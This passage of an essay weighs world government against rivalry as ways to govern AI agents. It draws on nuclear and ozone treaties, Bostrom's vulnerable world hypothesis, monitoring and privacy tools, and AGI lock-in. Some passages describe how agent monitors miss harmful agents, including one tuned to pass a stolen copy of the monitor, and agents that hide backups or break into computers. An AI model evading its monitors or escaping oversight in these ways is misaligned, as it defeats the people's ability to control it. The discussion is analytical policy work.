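The committee wanted the Authority to do advanced research itself, because inspectors who fell behind would not recognise a new threat. Its plan concentrated on uranium because nobody can make a bomb from knowledge alone, and experts believed the ore was rare. The plan relied on openness rather than punishment.

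President Truman did not trust the Soviets enough for that. He chose Bernard Baruch, an experienced presidential adviser, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs at first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the country would reduce its stockpile in stages, each starting only once the corresponding stage of international control was in place.

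The Soviet counterproposal, the Gromyko Plan, reversed the order by having countries destroy their bombs before setting up controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was close to having a bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might preserve America's lead even briefly. The Americans were worried about Soviet troops in Europe as their own soldiers went home, according to a history from OSTI, the US energy department's information office. On 31 December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union abstaining because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

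Fearon's commitment problem fits this dispute well. Both plans aimed for a world without national nuclear weapons, but the side that acted first would be vulnerable if the other didn't follow through. If the Americans disarmed first, the Soviets could continue their bomb program in secret. If the Soviets admitted inspectors first, they would reveal the location of their mines and factories to a country that still had the bomb, and they couldn't take that information back. Dividing the process into smaller stages would have reduced these risks but not removed them.

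It is also possible that no sequence would have worked. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered, the plan's failure is better evidence about his aims than about whether a world authority can work.

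The Authority would have been only a partial world government, because it would have controlled one industry everywhere but had no army. Punishing a great power would still have meant persuading other great powers to do it. The Authority's main source of control would also have weakened, because uranium turned out to be much more common than experts had thought. Plans to control AI through computer chips similarly depend on chips staying scarce.

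### Deterrence, inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Without the Authority, the world avoided nuclear war but not an arms race. The two superpowers and their allies had built well over 50,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. Each side held back from using them largely because the other could destroy it in return.

Inspection developed more slowly and in a weaker form. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. His offer led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The agency monitors nuclear material but does not own the world's supply. The offer partly backfired, since France, India and Pakistan received help for peaceful uses and later built bombs. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for decades. Summerscales credits satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling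 with ending the deadlock, because they let countries monitor one another from a distance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined these inspections with a bargain. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections, and received access to peaceful technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty was only part of the reason, since many countries relied on an ally's weapons or never wanted their own.

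Nuclear weapons have not led to a world authority in eighty years. But the measures used instead may work less well for AI agents. Deterrence requires an opponent that can be located and has something it can't replace, while an agent may have hidden backups and no traceable owner. A bomb programme needs large factories, but a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. Sharing peaceful nuclear technology helped some countries build weapons, and the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of AI is probably even harder to draw.

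### The Montreal Protocol

Assadi also mentions the campaign against CFCs, which clearly succeeded without a ruler. These chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Each country gained from using them but shared the damage with everyone else. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

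To discourage countries from staying out, the treaty required members to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out less attractive as membership grew. Poorer countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

The ten agents that share a message channel could use a similar method. An agent gains 8 points by flooding the channel. Suppose each member of the agreement refuses to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 2 points for each refusal. An outsider still does better by flooding if the agreement has three members or fewer, and it breaks even at four. With five members, it loses 10 points and does better by joining, so the agreement can then spread without anyone ordering agents to join. This calculation ignores what members lose by refusing to trade, and that loss could stop the first five from joining.

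Conditions also favoured the real Montreal Protocol. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Scientists can also detect the gases in the atmosphere, and in 2018 they reported unexpected emissions that researchers later traced largely to eastern China. Giving up a coolant is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a decisive lead in AI, which may have no substitute. The protocol is a better model for narrow rules, such as a ban on one dangerous kind of agent, than for slowing AI development as a whole.

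### Generations and survivors

People in all these cases grew old and died, and their successors often wanted something else. Assadi considers this turnover a major reason why values change in human societies. Future AI systems need not age, their developers could store their goals without copying errors, and anyone in control of them could reset them if their goals drifted. An empire run by such systems might avoid the succession crises that weakened human dynasties, so the fall of past empires is only limited reassurance. Treaties might also last longer, because the agent that made a promise would still be there to keep it. For now, though, AI agents may change faster than people do, because companies replace their models far more often than one generation of people replaces another.

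Like evolution's record of progress, history comes only from survivors. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1946, the probability of eighty years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. At an annual risk of 0.1% it would be 92%, and at 3% it would be 9%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore fairly strong evidence against an annual risk of 3%, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Rivalry without a world government could have been quite safe, or we could have been moderately lucky.

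Even this calculation may be too generous, because it assumes that people would survive a nuclear war to record it. That is probably true of most such wars, but not of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

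## How much watching enforcement would need, and what that means for privacy

Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods without learning about anyone's private life, but inspectors of AI agents might find it harder to avoid seeing private information. How closely they have to look depends partly on what the agents can lose.

Suppose an authority checks a random sample of activity on the channel that ten agents share, and recognises nine out of ten of the floods it looks at. The penalty times the chance of detection must exceed the 8 points that flooding gains, so the authority must check more than the following shares:

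| Most the agent can lose | Share of activity to check |
|---|---|
| 800 | 1.1% |
| 80 | 11% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 8 | checking everything is not enough |

Weak penalties therefore lead to more watching. If an agent has to put down a deposit of 800 points before it can use the channel, an occasional check is enough. But deposits shut out owners with little money, and whoever holds them could refuse to give them back. They also won't stop an owner who is willing to lose the deposit to cause harm.

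### What an authority could watch

An authority could look at anything from the machines that agents run on to the people who use them.

| What it watches | What it learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Who has how much computing power, and where | What the agents are doing |
| Registered identities | Which agent took part in a transaction, and whose it was | Agents that never registered |
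| Actions | Payments, contacts and the number of messages | Plans that no agent has acted on yet |
| Records and messages | Instructions, memory and conversations | Records kept somewhere else |
| People | Whatever they say and do near a camera or microphone | Very little |

Flooding a channel with messages is easy to police because the channel's owner can count each agent's messages without reading them. A plan to make a weapon is harder to detect because buying the materials may look like ordinary shopping until somebody reads the messages.

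Reading an agent's records can amount to watching its user. Imagine an assistant that renews a prescription for antidepressants, asks the landlord for another week to pay the rent, and helps write an email to a divorce lawyer. An inspector who opened its records to check whether it was flooding a service with requests would learn about the user's health, money and marriage. The records would also contain the landlord's replies, though the landlord never chose to use the assistant.

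Leaving the messages unread protects privacy less than it might seem. A phone company can sometimes infer from numbers and times alone that a customer is having an affair or receiving chemotherapy. A list of an agent's payments and contacts could easily reveal as much.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why a society might resort to watching everyone. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one so far by luck. If people could have made a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

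Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

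| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb | A few people who want destruction | Policing that stops them beforehand |
| 2a | Whoever strikes first with nuclear weapons is safe | A few powerful states | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm | Global governance |
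| 0 | A physics experiment destroys the planet | Careful people who miscalculate | More caution, though it may not be enough |

The case for watching everyone rests mainly on Type 1. Punishment cannot deter people who don't care what happens to them, so the police would have to notice their preparations and intervene. Bostrom thinks such a threat could also require global governance, because some states might refuse to watch their citizens closely enough.

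Most of the competition between AI agents looks more like Type 2b. Each act of flooding does slight harm, but the damage builds up. Bostrom points out that an authority can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape, so it doesn't need closer surveillance unless the harmful behaviour is very hard to observe. For Type 2a, he thinks better domestic surveillance might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their own people. His argument therefore supports intense surveillance of agents that could help almost anyone kill millions, but not of every agent that might cheat or overload a network.

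### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "freedom tag", a name he chose to sound Orwellian. Everyone would wear one around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI would interpret the pictures and sound in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them. The authorities would not have to break encryption, because the cameras would capture whatever people typed or read.

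He calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1% of world output. The system might save money overall by preventing ordinary crime. He thought falling costs might soon bring the price to $140, and was not estimating what the system would have cost in 2019.

Personal AI agents could make much of the tag unnecessary. People willingly adopt assistants that can read their screens, messages and calendars because they are useful, and these assistants collect a lot of what the tag would record. If an authority could demand those records, it would only need to add the tag's cameras.

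Bostrom offers one reason for building the system but does not recommend it, and he leaves the overall balance open. He worries that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority find and suppress unusual ways of life, and make people bland and guarded. Even if a government built the system and left it switched off, it would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for a worse government to use. But building it could take many years, while a dangerous discovery might spread online within days, so a society that waited for proof of the danger might act too late.

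Readers disagree about how far this commits him to mass surveillance. One commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, insisted that he calls it necessary only if a single malicious act could start a pandemic that kills billions. That is slightly too narrow, because he also says that a *general* ability to survive Type 1 inventions would require such surveillance. But he never says that such an invention exists.

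### Objections to watching everyone

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see the hypothesis as the most dramatic example of accepting security thinking uncritically. A threat, such as an approaching army, has an identifiable source and may go away, but a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm, so emergency measures against risks can spread without limit. They also ask who gets to speak for "humanity", and fear that a global security elite would protect its own interests in humanity's name. This is a good reason to distrust whoever would run the system, but it leaves open what to do if a Type 1 invention appears.

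Even a well-run surveillance system that voters had approved might do damage. People who know someone may be watching have a reason to avoid strange ideas, including ones that later turn out to be right. Bostrom suggests that safety from crime could help trust grow. Surveillance could also plausibly weaken trust, since people who can check everything about one another have less need for it.

Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes two additions to Bostrom's remedies for technologies that could destroy civilization. The first is for researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that governments could avoid the dangerous branches. The map could make some surveillance unnecessary by showing which technologies need watching, but it would also guide anyone looking for a destructive one.

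Ćirković's other proposal is to oppose totalitarianism, which he thinks creates many of the people who want destruction. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could produce some of the people it was supposed to catch. But Ye is fictional, and he uses her story as a thought experiment.

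Bostrom had already argued that shrinking the apocalyptic residual would help only a little. He guesses that halving it would reduce Type 1 risk by 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one person from this group or a hundred thousand. That range spans five powers of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of them, halving the group makes a difference only when that number falls within a band 0.3 powers of ten wide, about 6% of the range.

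This part of his argument may be weaker for AI agents than for people. A developer can retrain a model and change the behaviour of every new copy, which nobody can do to a human population. But someone with a stolen model could retrain it to be destructive and run as many copies as the available computers could handle.

### Hammond's x-ray glasses

Privacy could also disappear without a world government. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. They even work on old photographs. He thinks voluntary restraint would fail, because the glasses create a collective action problem. He sees three ways in which society could respond:

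- People could change their culture, accepting nudity and other norms for a life without privacy.
- They could adapt by wearing lead underwear and rebuilding their walls.
- They could ban or regulate the glasses and create an authority to inspect everyone's eyewear.

Hammond thinks the glasses are barely a metaphor, since AI can already identify people by their walk and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. For AI agents, adaptation would mean computers that are hard to break into and messages outsiders can't read. He hopes defensive AI will make this the easiest response. If it doesn't, he expects more demand for inspectors.

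The United States responded in all three ways after the September 2001 attacks, and Hammond thinks it overreacted. Fear of flying plausibly caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The fear faded, but the airport checks and surveillance powers remained.

Easier monitoring may also enlarge the authority that uses it. In a second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American government between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines reached new areas, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the bureaucracy grew. AI could have a similar effect, although Hammond thinks automation might instead reduce the number of officials.

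He expects constitutional rights to shift the most intrusive monitoring into private hands. The American Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves, but it doesn't apply to an employer who uses a hidden lie detector. In his third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he extends this to gated communities, private cities and neighbourhoods that share their doorbell cameras, all of which would work rather like airports.

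In Hammond's own forecast for the 2040s, few people without private security venture outside the guarded cities. Customers could in theory leave a company that watched them too closely, but the next company would watch them too. A fair comparison therefore sets a world authority's surveillance against this private surveillance, not against the privacy people have today.

### A million false alarms

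Watching everyone would also produce mostly false alarms if harmful agents are rare. Suppose there are a billion AI agents and one in a million is harmful, which makes 1,000. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would flag 990 harmful agents and about a million innocent ones, so about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

| Innocent agents wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
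|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 91% |

Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The monitor in the top row flags a thousand innocent agents for each harmful one, which is ten times that ratio.

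How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged agent. Pausing a million agents for a few seconds would be a nuisance. If a human reviewer instead opened each agent's records, a million users who had done nothing wrong would lose some privacy. If each review took ten minutes and another million agents were flagged every day, the work would require about 21,000 reviewers.

A second monitor of the same quality could check the flagged agents before any person did. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, about 980 harmful agents and 1,000 innocent ones would still be flagged. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, since both monitors might well flag a medical researcher's agent that asks about viruses.

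The monitor also misses ten harmful agents. That hardly matters if they can only flood channels, but it could be fatal if each of them can start a pandemic. To miss fewer than one on average, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.9% of them, and making it more sensitive would normally produce more false alarms. An owner who obtained a copy of the monitor could also test thousands of variants of a harmful agent against it and release one that passed. Surveillance is therefore least reliable at preventing disasters that a single agent could cause, even though those disasters are the best argument for it.

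### Learning one fact and nothing else

A sniffer dog can tell a guard whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog to illustrate its aim of controlling who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. Three problems usually make this difficult. Anyone who receives information can copy it. Information comes in bundles, as when a driver's licence shows a barman the holder's name and address as well as their age. And an overseer who prevents misuse needs access to the information, so someone must oversee them too.

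Cryptography can reduce all three. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result without any of them seeing the data. Suppose three companies want to publish the total number of their agents that broke a rule last month, but none wants to reveal its own figure. Each company splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of three inspectors.

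| | Inspector A | Inspector B | Inspector C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 11 | −9 | 3 | 5 |
| Company 2 | 2 | 10 | −4 | 8 |
| Company 3 | −6 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Sum | 7 | 2 | 8 | 17 |

Each inspector adds up one column and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 17, the correct total, but each inspector has seen only numbers that look random. Real systems draw the pieces from a huge range, so a single piece gives no hint of the secret. Two dishonest inspectors who pooled their pieces would lack the third, but all three together could recover every number.

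Even a correct total reveals some information, because Company 1 can subtract its own figure to find that the other two add up to 12. Another technique, differential privacy, limits what anyone can infer about a single contributor by adding a small random amount to published results.

Trask and colleagues call these two protections input privacy and output privacy. Their framework also includes proof that the data are genuine and the calculation correct, and control over who may change the rules. Such a system could search the records of the assistant with the divorce lawyer for signs of an attack and report only "yes" or "no", so the inspector would never see the emails. But the user would need to know that nobody had changed the search, and the inspector would need to know that the agent had no second set of records.

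Some of these tools are much more mature than others. People use encrypted messaging and digital signatures every day, and the US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to its 2020 results. Estonian researchers used multi-party computation to study whether students with jobs are less likely to graduate, without merging tax and education records. But computing on encrypted data is still much slower than ordinary computing, so searching the full records of a billion agents this way is probably not yet practical.

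A government could also misuse a system that worked perfectly. Trask and colleagues stress that their tools are morally neutral and that a system's users may not share its designers' ideals. Software that looks for attacks could be used to look for dissidents, and it could give the police their names without any inspector reading their emails. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, but under a world government those bodies would have to stay independent of the only authority there was.

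### The case for optimism about privacy

Ben Garfinkel, one of Trask's co-authors, thinks the history of privacy is more encouraging than most people assume. He distinguishes *social* privacy, which people lose when family, neighbours or colleagues find out things about them, from *institutional* privacy, which they lose to governments and companies. Before industrialisation, families often slept in a single room and everyone in a village knew everyone else. Separate bedrooms, cars and search engines gave people more social privacy. But institutional privacy shrank, as governments and companies learned far more about people than any medieval king could have known about his subjects.

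AI agents seem likely to continue both trends. Someone who asks an agent about a rash doesn't have to tell a relative, but the agent's operator may keep a record of the question.

Garfinkel hopes that AI could eventually reverse the loss of institutional privacy. Institutions often collect a lot because they can't learn the one fact they need without learning others. Airport body scanners used to show guards a detailed image of each passenger's naked body, until new software replaced it with a simple cartoon figure. If AI did the work of guards and clerks on encrypted data, institutions might in principle serve people without learning anything about them.

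He presents this as a possibility that depends on much better technology, and he expects AI to harm institutional privacy in the near term. Better tools would also help mainly with honest institutions. They would take away a government's excuse that it needs to read everything, but they wouldn't stop a government from reading everything anyway.

### Number plates for agents

A road camera can record a number plate without recording who is in the car or why they are travelling. Identifiers could work similarly for AI agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes one for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and describes this as most worthwhile when a system makes payments or contacts real people.

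An agent can have an identifier without revealing its owner to everyone. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a global identifier, which works anywhere on the internet, from a local one, which works only within the agent's home network. The home network can confirm that the agent exists. It could also withhold the owner's name until a court asked for it, so a shop would know that somebody was answerable for the agent without knowing who.

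Identifiers also make narrower investigations possible. If the same agent attacked three companies, an encrypted search could find the identifier that appears in all three sets of logs and leave the others hidden. Without identifiers, investigators might have to read the records of every agent that visited any of the companies.

According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), criminals could steal agents' identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. An identifier that never changed would also let anyone who collected logs follow a person's agents from the pharmacy to the bank. Changing it for each transaction would prevent that, but the home network could still link all the identifiers to that person. A government that controlled the network could also cut off a critic's agents all at once.

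The technical standards exist but are not yet widely used, and hardly any entries in the public blockchain registry of agents were genuine. Registration becomes valuable only when banks, shops and other agents refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Even then, it won't stop agents that break into computers, because they don't ask for permission.

### Checking only the hardware

An authority could monitor the machines that agents run on instead of reading the agents' records. It could track advanced chips from the factory, measure how much electricity data centres use, and require operators to report large computing jobs. This would show who was able to run a million agents without exposing private messages, such as those a person's assistant had written to a lawyer.

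Some chips can sign a statement about which software they are running. An inspector could then confirm that a data centre was running an approved model without seeing its users' conversations. The method works only if the inspector can trust the chip's manufacturer and nobody has tampered with the chip. The basic technology is on sale, but no international agreement uses it to govern AI agents.

Of all these methods, hardware checks reveal the least about individuals. But if the authority could enforce them by switching chips off remotely, it could shut down a country's hospitals and banks along with its AI agents. A hacker who stole the controls could do the same.

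Hardware checks also can't tell a harmful agent from a harmless one on the same machine, and they miss agents that run on ordinary laptops. For now, the largest groups of agents need data centres, which are hard to hide. If better software lets dangerous agents run on fewer and cheaper chips, inspectors will learn less from checking hardware and have more reason to ask for the records.

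## Freedom under an authority with no rival

An authority that could switch off any data centre in the world would have enormous power over people, even if it never looked into their private lives. Whether people could be free under it depends partly on what freedom means.

### A ruler who rarely acts

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone uses it. This is stricter than the common view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may never receive an order or a beating, but the master could change his mind at any moment. Pettit calls being subject to such power domination. His later book *Just Freedom* (2014) gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald lets her do almost anything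 she likes. Her choices still depend on his permission.

Interference can also exist without domination. Pettit thinks people remain free under laws they control together, because officials then can't use force as they please. A tax inspector whom people can take to court may interfere with them more than Torvald interferes with Nora, but dominates them less.

| Authority | Does it interfere? | Could it interfere at will? |
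|---|---|---|
| A machine that prevents catastrophes and that nobody can overrule | Almost never | Yes |
| Inspectors who enforce laws that voters can change | Often | No |
| A secret police force that answers only to a dictator | Often | Yes |

The superintelligence that Bostrom imagines, which guarantees security and otherwise stays out of sight, belongs in the first row. People living under it might be freer than anyone has ever been if freedom means non-interference, since it would prevent wars and do little else. If freedom means non-domination, they would all be unfree, as Nora is.

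The philosopher Matthew Kramer defends the first view with a story about a gentle giant who lives near a village. The giant could easily enslave the villagers but almost certainly never will, because he likes to be left alone. Kramer thinks the giant's strength alone hardly makes them less free. That confidence is harder to justify for an institution that lasts for centuries. If an authority had a 1% chance of turning on its subjects in each decade, the chance that it would do so within a thousand years would be about 63%. So even someone who cares only about actual interference has a reason to worry about a power that nobody can remove.

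### People, communities and AI agents

People who rely on AI agents to pay their bills, book their doctors and do much of their work would be easy to control. An authority could punish them severely without arresting them, just by refusing to let their agents run.

Communities may want freedom as well. One town might ban AI agents from its schools, while another might give agents more independence than its neighbours would tolerate. A worldwide rule could prevent both, even if it left each resident free in most other ways. But communities can dominate their members. Someone who wants to leave a strict religious group may need an outside power to protect them, and a world authority could provide that protection everywhere.

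Nobody knows whether AI agents have interests of their own. If they don't, restrictions on them matter only because of their effects on people. If they do, most of them are already almost completely dominated, since their owners can read their memories, change their goals and delete them. A world authority would add another master, though it might also stop owners from mistreating their agents.

Asking the agents whether they felt free would not be enough to show that they were, because a developer could train an agent to want only what the authority allows, much as Shulman's copied minds might accept deletion. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected to defining freedom as the ability to do what one wants, because people could then become free by learning to want less.

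### Kant's objection and its critics

Kant expected a universal state to be both oppressive and weak. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so merging all states under one power would produce a "soulless despotism" that stifled what was good in people and then fell into anarchy. This is partly why he recommended a federation, although he thought states without a common ruler were always in danger of war. He thought differences of language and religion helped keep peoples from merging, and that peace should rest on a balance between vigorous rivals.

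AI makes the breakup in this prediction less likely, since size alone might not break up a world state run by AI agents, but it makes the despotism more likely. Subjects of past empires often escaped bad laws because they lived too far away for anyone to enforce them, and a government staffed by AI agents could enforce its laws even in distant places.

Modern defenders of world government reply that it need not resemble the universal monarchy Kant feared. The political theorist Luis Cabrera, in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004), argues for democratic institutions above the state and treats the European Union as a partial model. According to the interviewer Peter Robinson in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks big government can be good if it has a basis in Christian ethics and follows subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest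 unit able to solve a problem should deal with it.

Robinson's guest, the technology investor Peter Thiel, was not persuaded. He pointed out that a city such as Palo Alto would never decide how to control nuclear weapons, so the most important powers would end up at the top. A federation could still leave schools, taxes and most other matters to its members, but a central body with enough force to disarm every country also has enough force to take over their schools. Subsidiarity protects freedom only if the smaller units can refuse an order that breaks the rules.

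### No refuge, no rival and no example

Bostrom, who thinks a good singleton could be valuable, gives a clear account of why a bad one would be worse than a bad state. Suppose a country bans a valuable medical technology and jails doctors who object. Several things limit the damage:

- Healthier and richer countries may overtake it.
- Other states may intervene or invade.
- Some of its people may emigrate.
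- Foreign discoveries may eventually reach it anyway.
- Reformers can point to countries where patients do better.

If a world authority introduced the same ban, none of these protections would exist. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies inside itself to reduce this danger. That would help against honest mistakes, such as a ban that officials wrongly thought would save lives, but it would help less against a tyrant, who could abolish the variety.

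The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasizes emigration, or "voting with one's feet". It also argues that world government would worsen the problem of voter ignorance. One vote among billions almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study what their government does. People choosing where to live have more reason to study it, because their choice determines which government they live under. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues likewise found in their analysis of AI groups that the threat of leaving restrains leaders, though only in small groups.

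These protections are far from reliable today. For decades North Korea has had a much richer neighbour that speaks the same language, but its government has survived by closing the border and controlling the news. Refugees also need another country to let them in. Some people therefore already lack the protections that a world government would remove, but for everyone else the loss would be serious.

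### How long a world tyranny could last

Totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life, killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. War, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought them down. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says a stable regime would be hard to establish, because it would first need to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change.

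The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the most important problem for totalitarian regimes. Stalin's and Mao's successors kept their parties in power but relaxed much of the terror. In a passage he quotes in *What the Future Holds*, Caplan describes the dilemma of a totalitarian state that needs successors who still believe in it. If it isolates future leaders from the outside world, it falls behind freer countries, but if it doesn't, they see how much better those countries are doing. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no outside world to fall behind or learn from.

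In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but they show how much his worry depends on countries merging.

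Caplan was thinking about governments run by people. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, could eliminate the succession problem. This could lead to lock-in, where nobody inside or outside a government can change it or its values. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-based institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

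Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* restates the mechanism. In outline, it works like this:

1. The founders write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and want to uphold it.
2. They give the AGI the power to enforce the constitution.
3. They store copies of its neural network in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. Other AGIs do the daily work and change as they learn, so the institution regularly reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

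Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to make final rulings on disputes about the American constitution.

Storing copies is a surprisingly effective way to preserve an original. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage every year, and the institution compares all the copies annually and repairs any that differ from the majority. The original is lost only if more than half the copies are damaged in the same year.

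| Number of copies | Average time until most are damaged in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years |
| 11 | 2.3 billion years |

The calculation assumes that copies are damaged independently of one another. But one hacker might reach all 11 copies, or the copies might share a flaw that appears only in an unfamiliar situation. Perfect copying would also preserve the founders' mistakes. The first step is unsolved too, because nobody can yet reliably train an AI system to have exactly the goals its developers intend.

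A government could be locked in without being tyrannical, since its founders could write a constitution that guarantees free speech, local self-government and the right to move. But later generations would have no say in that constitution, even if they came to see parts of it as wrong. Many founders in 1750, for example, would probably have protected slavery.

### A competent government with the wrong aims

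Hanson had long feared that a world government might rot, destroy civilisation or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits he had missed the most worrying case, a competent government with bad values. He thinks today's forms of government could not manage the whole world and a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long, so their incompetence has been a safeguard.

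Under "futarchy", a system Hanson invented, people vote on how to measure success, and the government adopts whichever policies betting markets predict will raise that measure. Suppose people gave a world futarchy the goals of lasting as long as possible and keeping its residents pleased. Hanson thinks it might be very effective at preventing rivals while the culture drifted and humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction. This could happen without anyone feeling oppressed.

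AI agents might provide the same competence without betting markets. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that better methods of government would make societies with bad goals fail faster and societies with good goals improve faster. He expects this to be useful in the long run, despite a painful transition, because the better societies would survive. That reasoning requires many societies, and a single world government would get only one attempt at choosing its goals.

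Others fear that a government without rivals would become incompetent. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, one speaker argues that large organisations without competitors decay until they can barely avoid destroying themselves, then collapse when two crises happen at once. A commenter objects that foreign competition doesn't explain why the American government works as well as it does, since internal politics does most to keep it stable.

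A world government could become both incompetent and repressive, because governments can be good at some things and bad at others. It might lose the ability to run hospitals but remain excellent at finding its opponents. AI makes this more plausible, since a few reliable systems could keep the police working while the rest of the government deteriorated.

### Domination without a world government

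Keeping the world divided would not by itself make people free. A powerful state can make a weak neighbour obey without invading it. Private power can dominate people too. Pettit wants governments to protect workers from employers and wives from husbands, as well as citizens from officials. If two or three companies ran the agents that handled everyone's money and medical care, each could threaten to cut off its customers. Customers could perhaps switch companies, but they would have little control over what any of them did.

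National governments have ended much private domination, including slavery and debt bondage in many countries. A world authority might also end domination by companies too powerful for any one country to control. But it would replace many lesser masters with one very strong one, so it would increase freedom only if people could control the new master better than the old ones.

Competition can also take away people's choices when nobody dominates them. Suppose most of the shopkeepers in a town would like to close on Sundays but stay open because the others do. Nobody orders them to work, and nobody has the power to, so they are free by both definitions, though they can't take the day off without losing customers. A law that closes every shop on Sundays would interfere with all of them and give most of them what they wanted.

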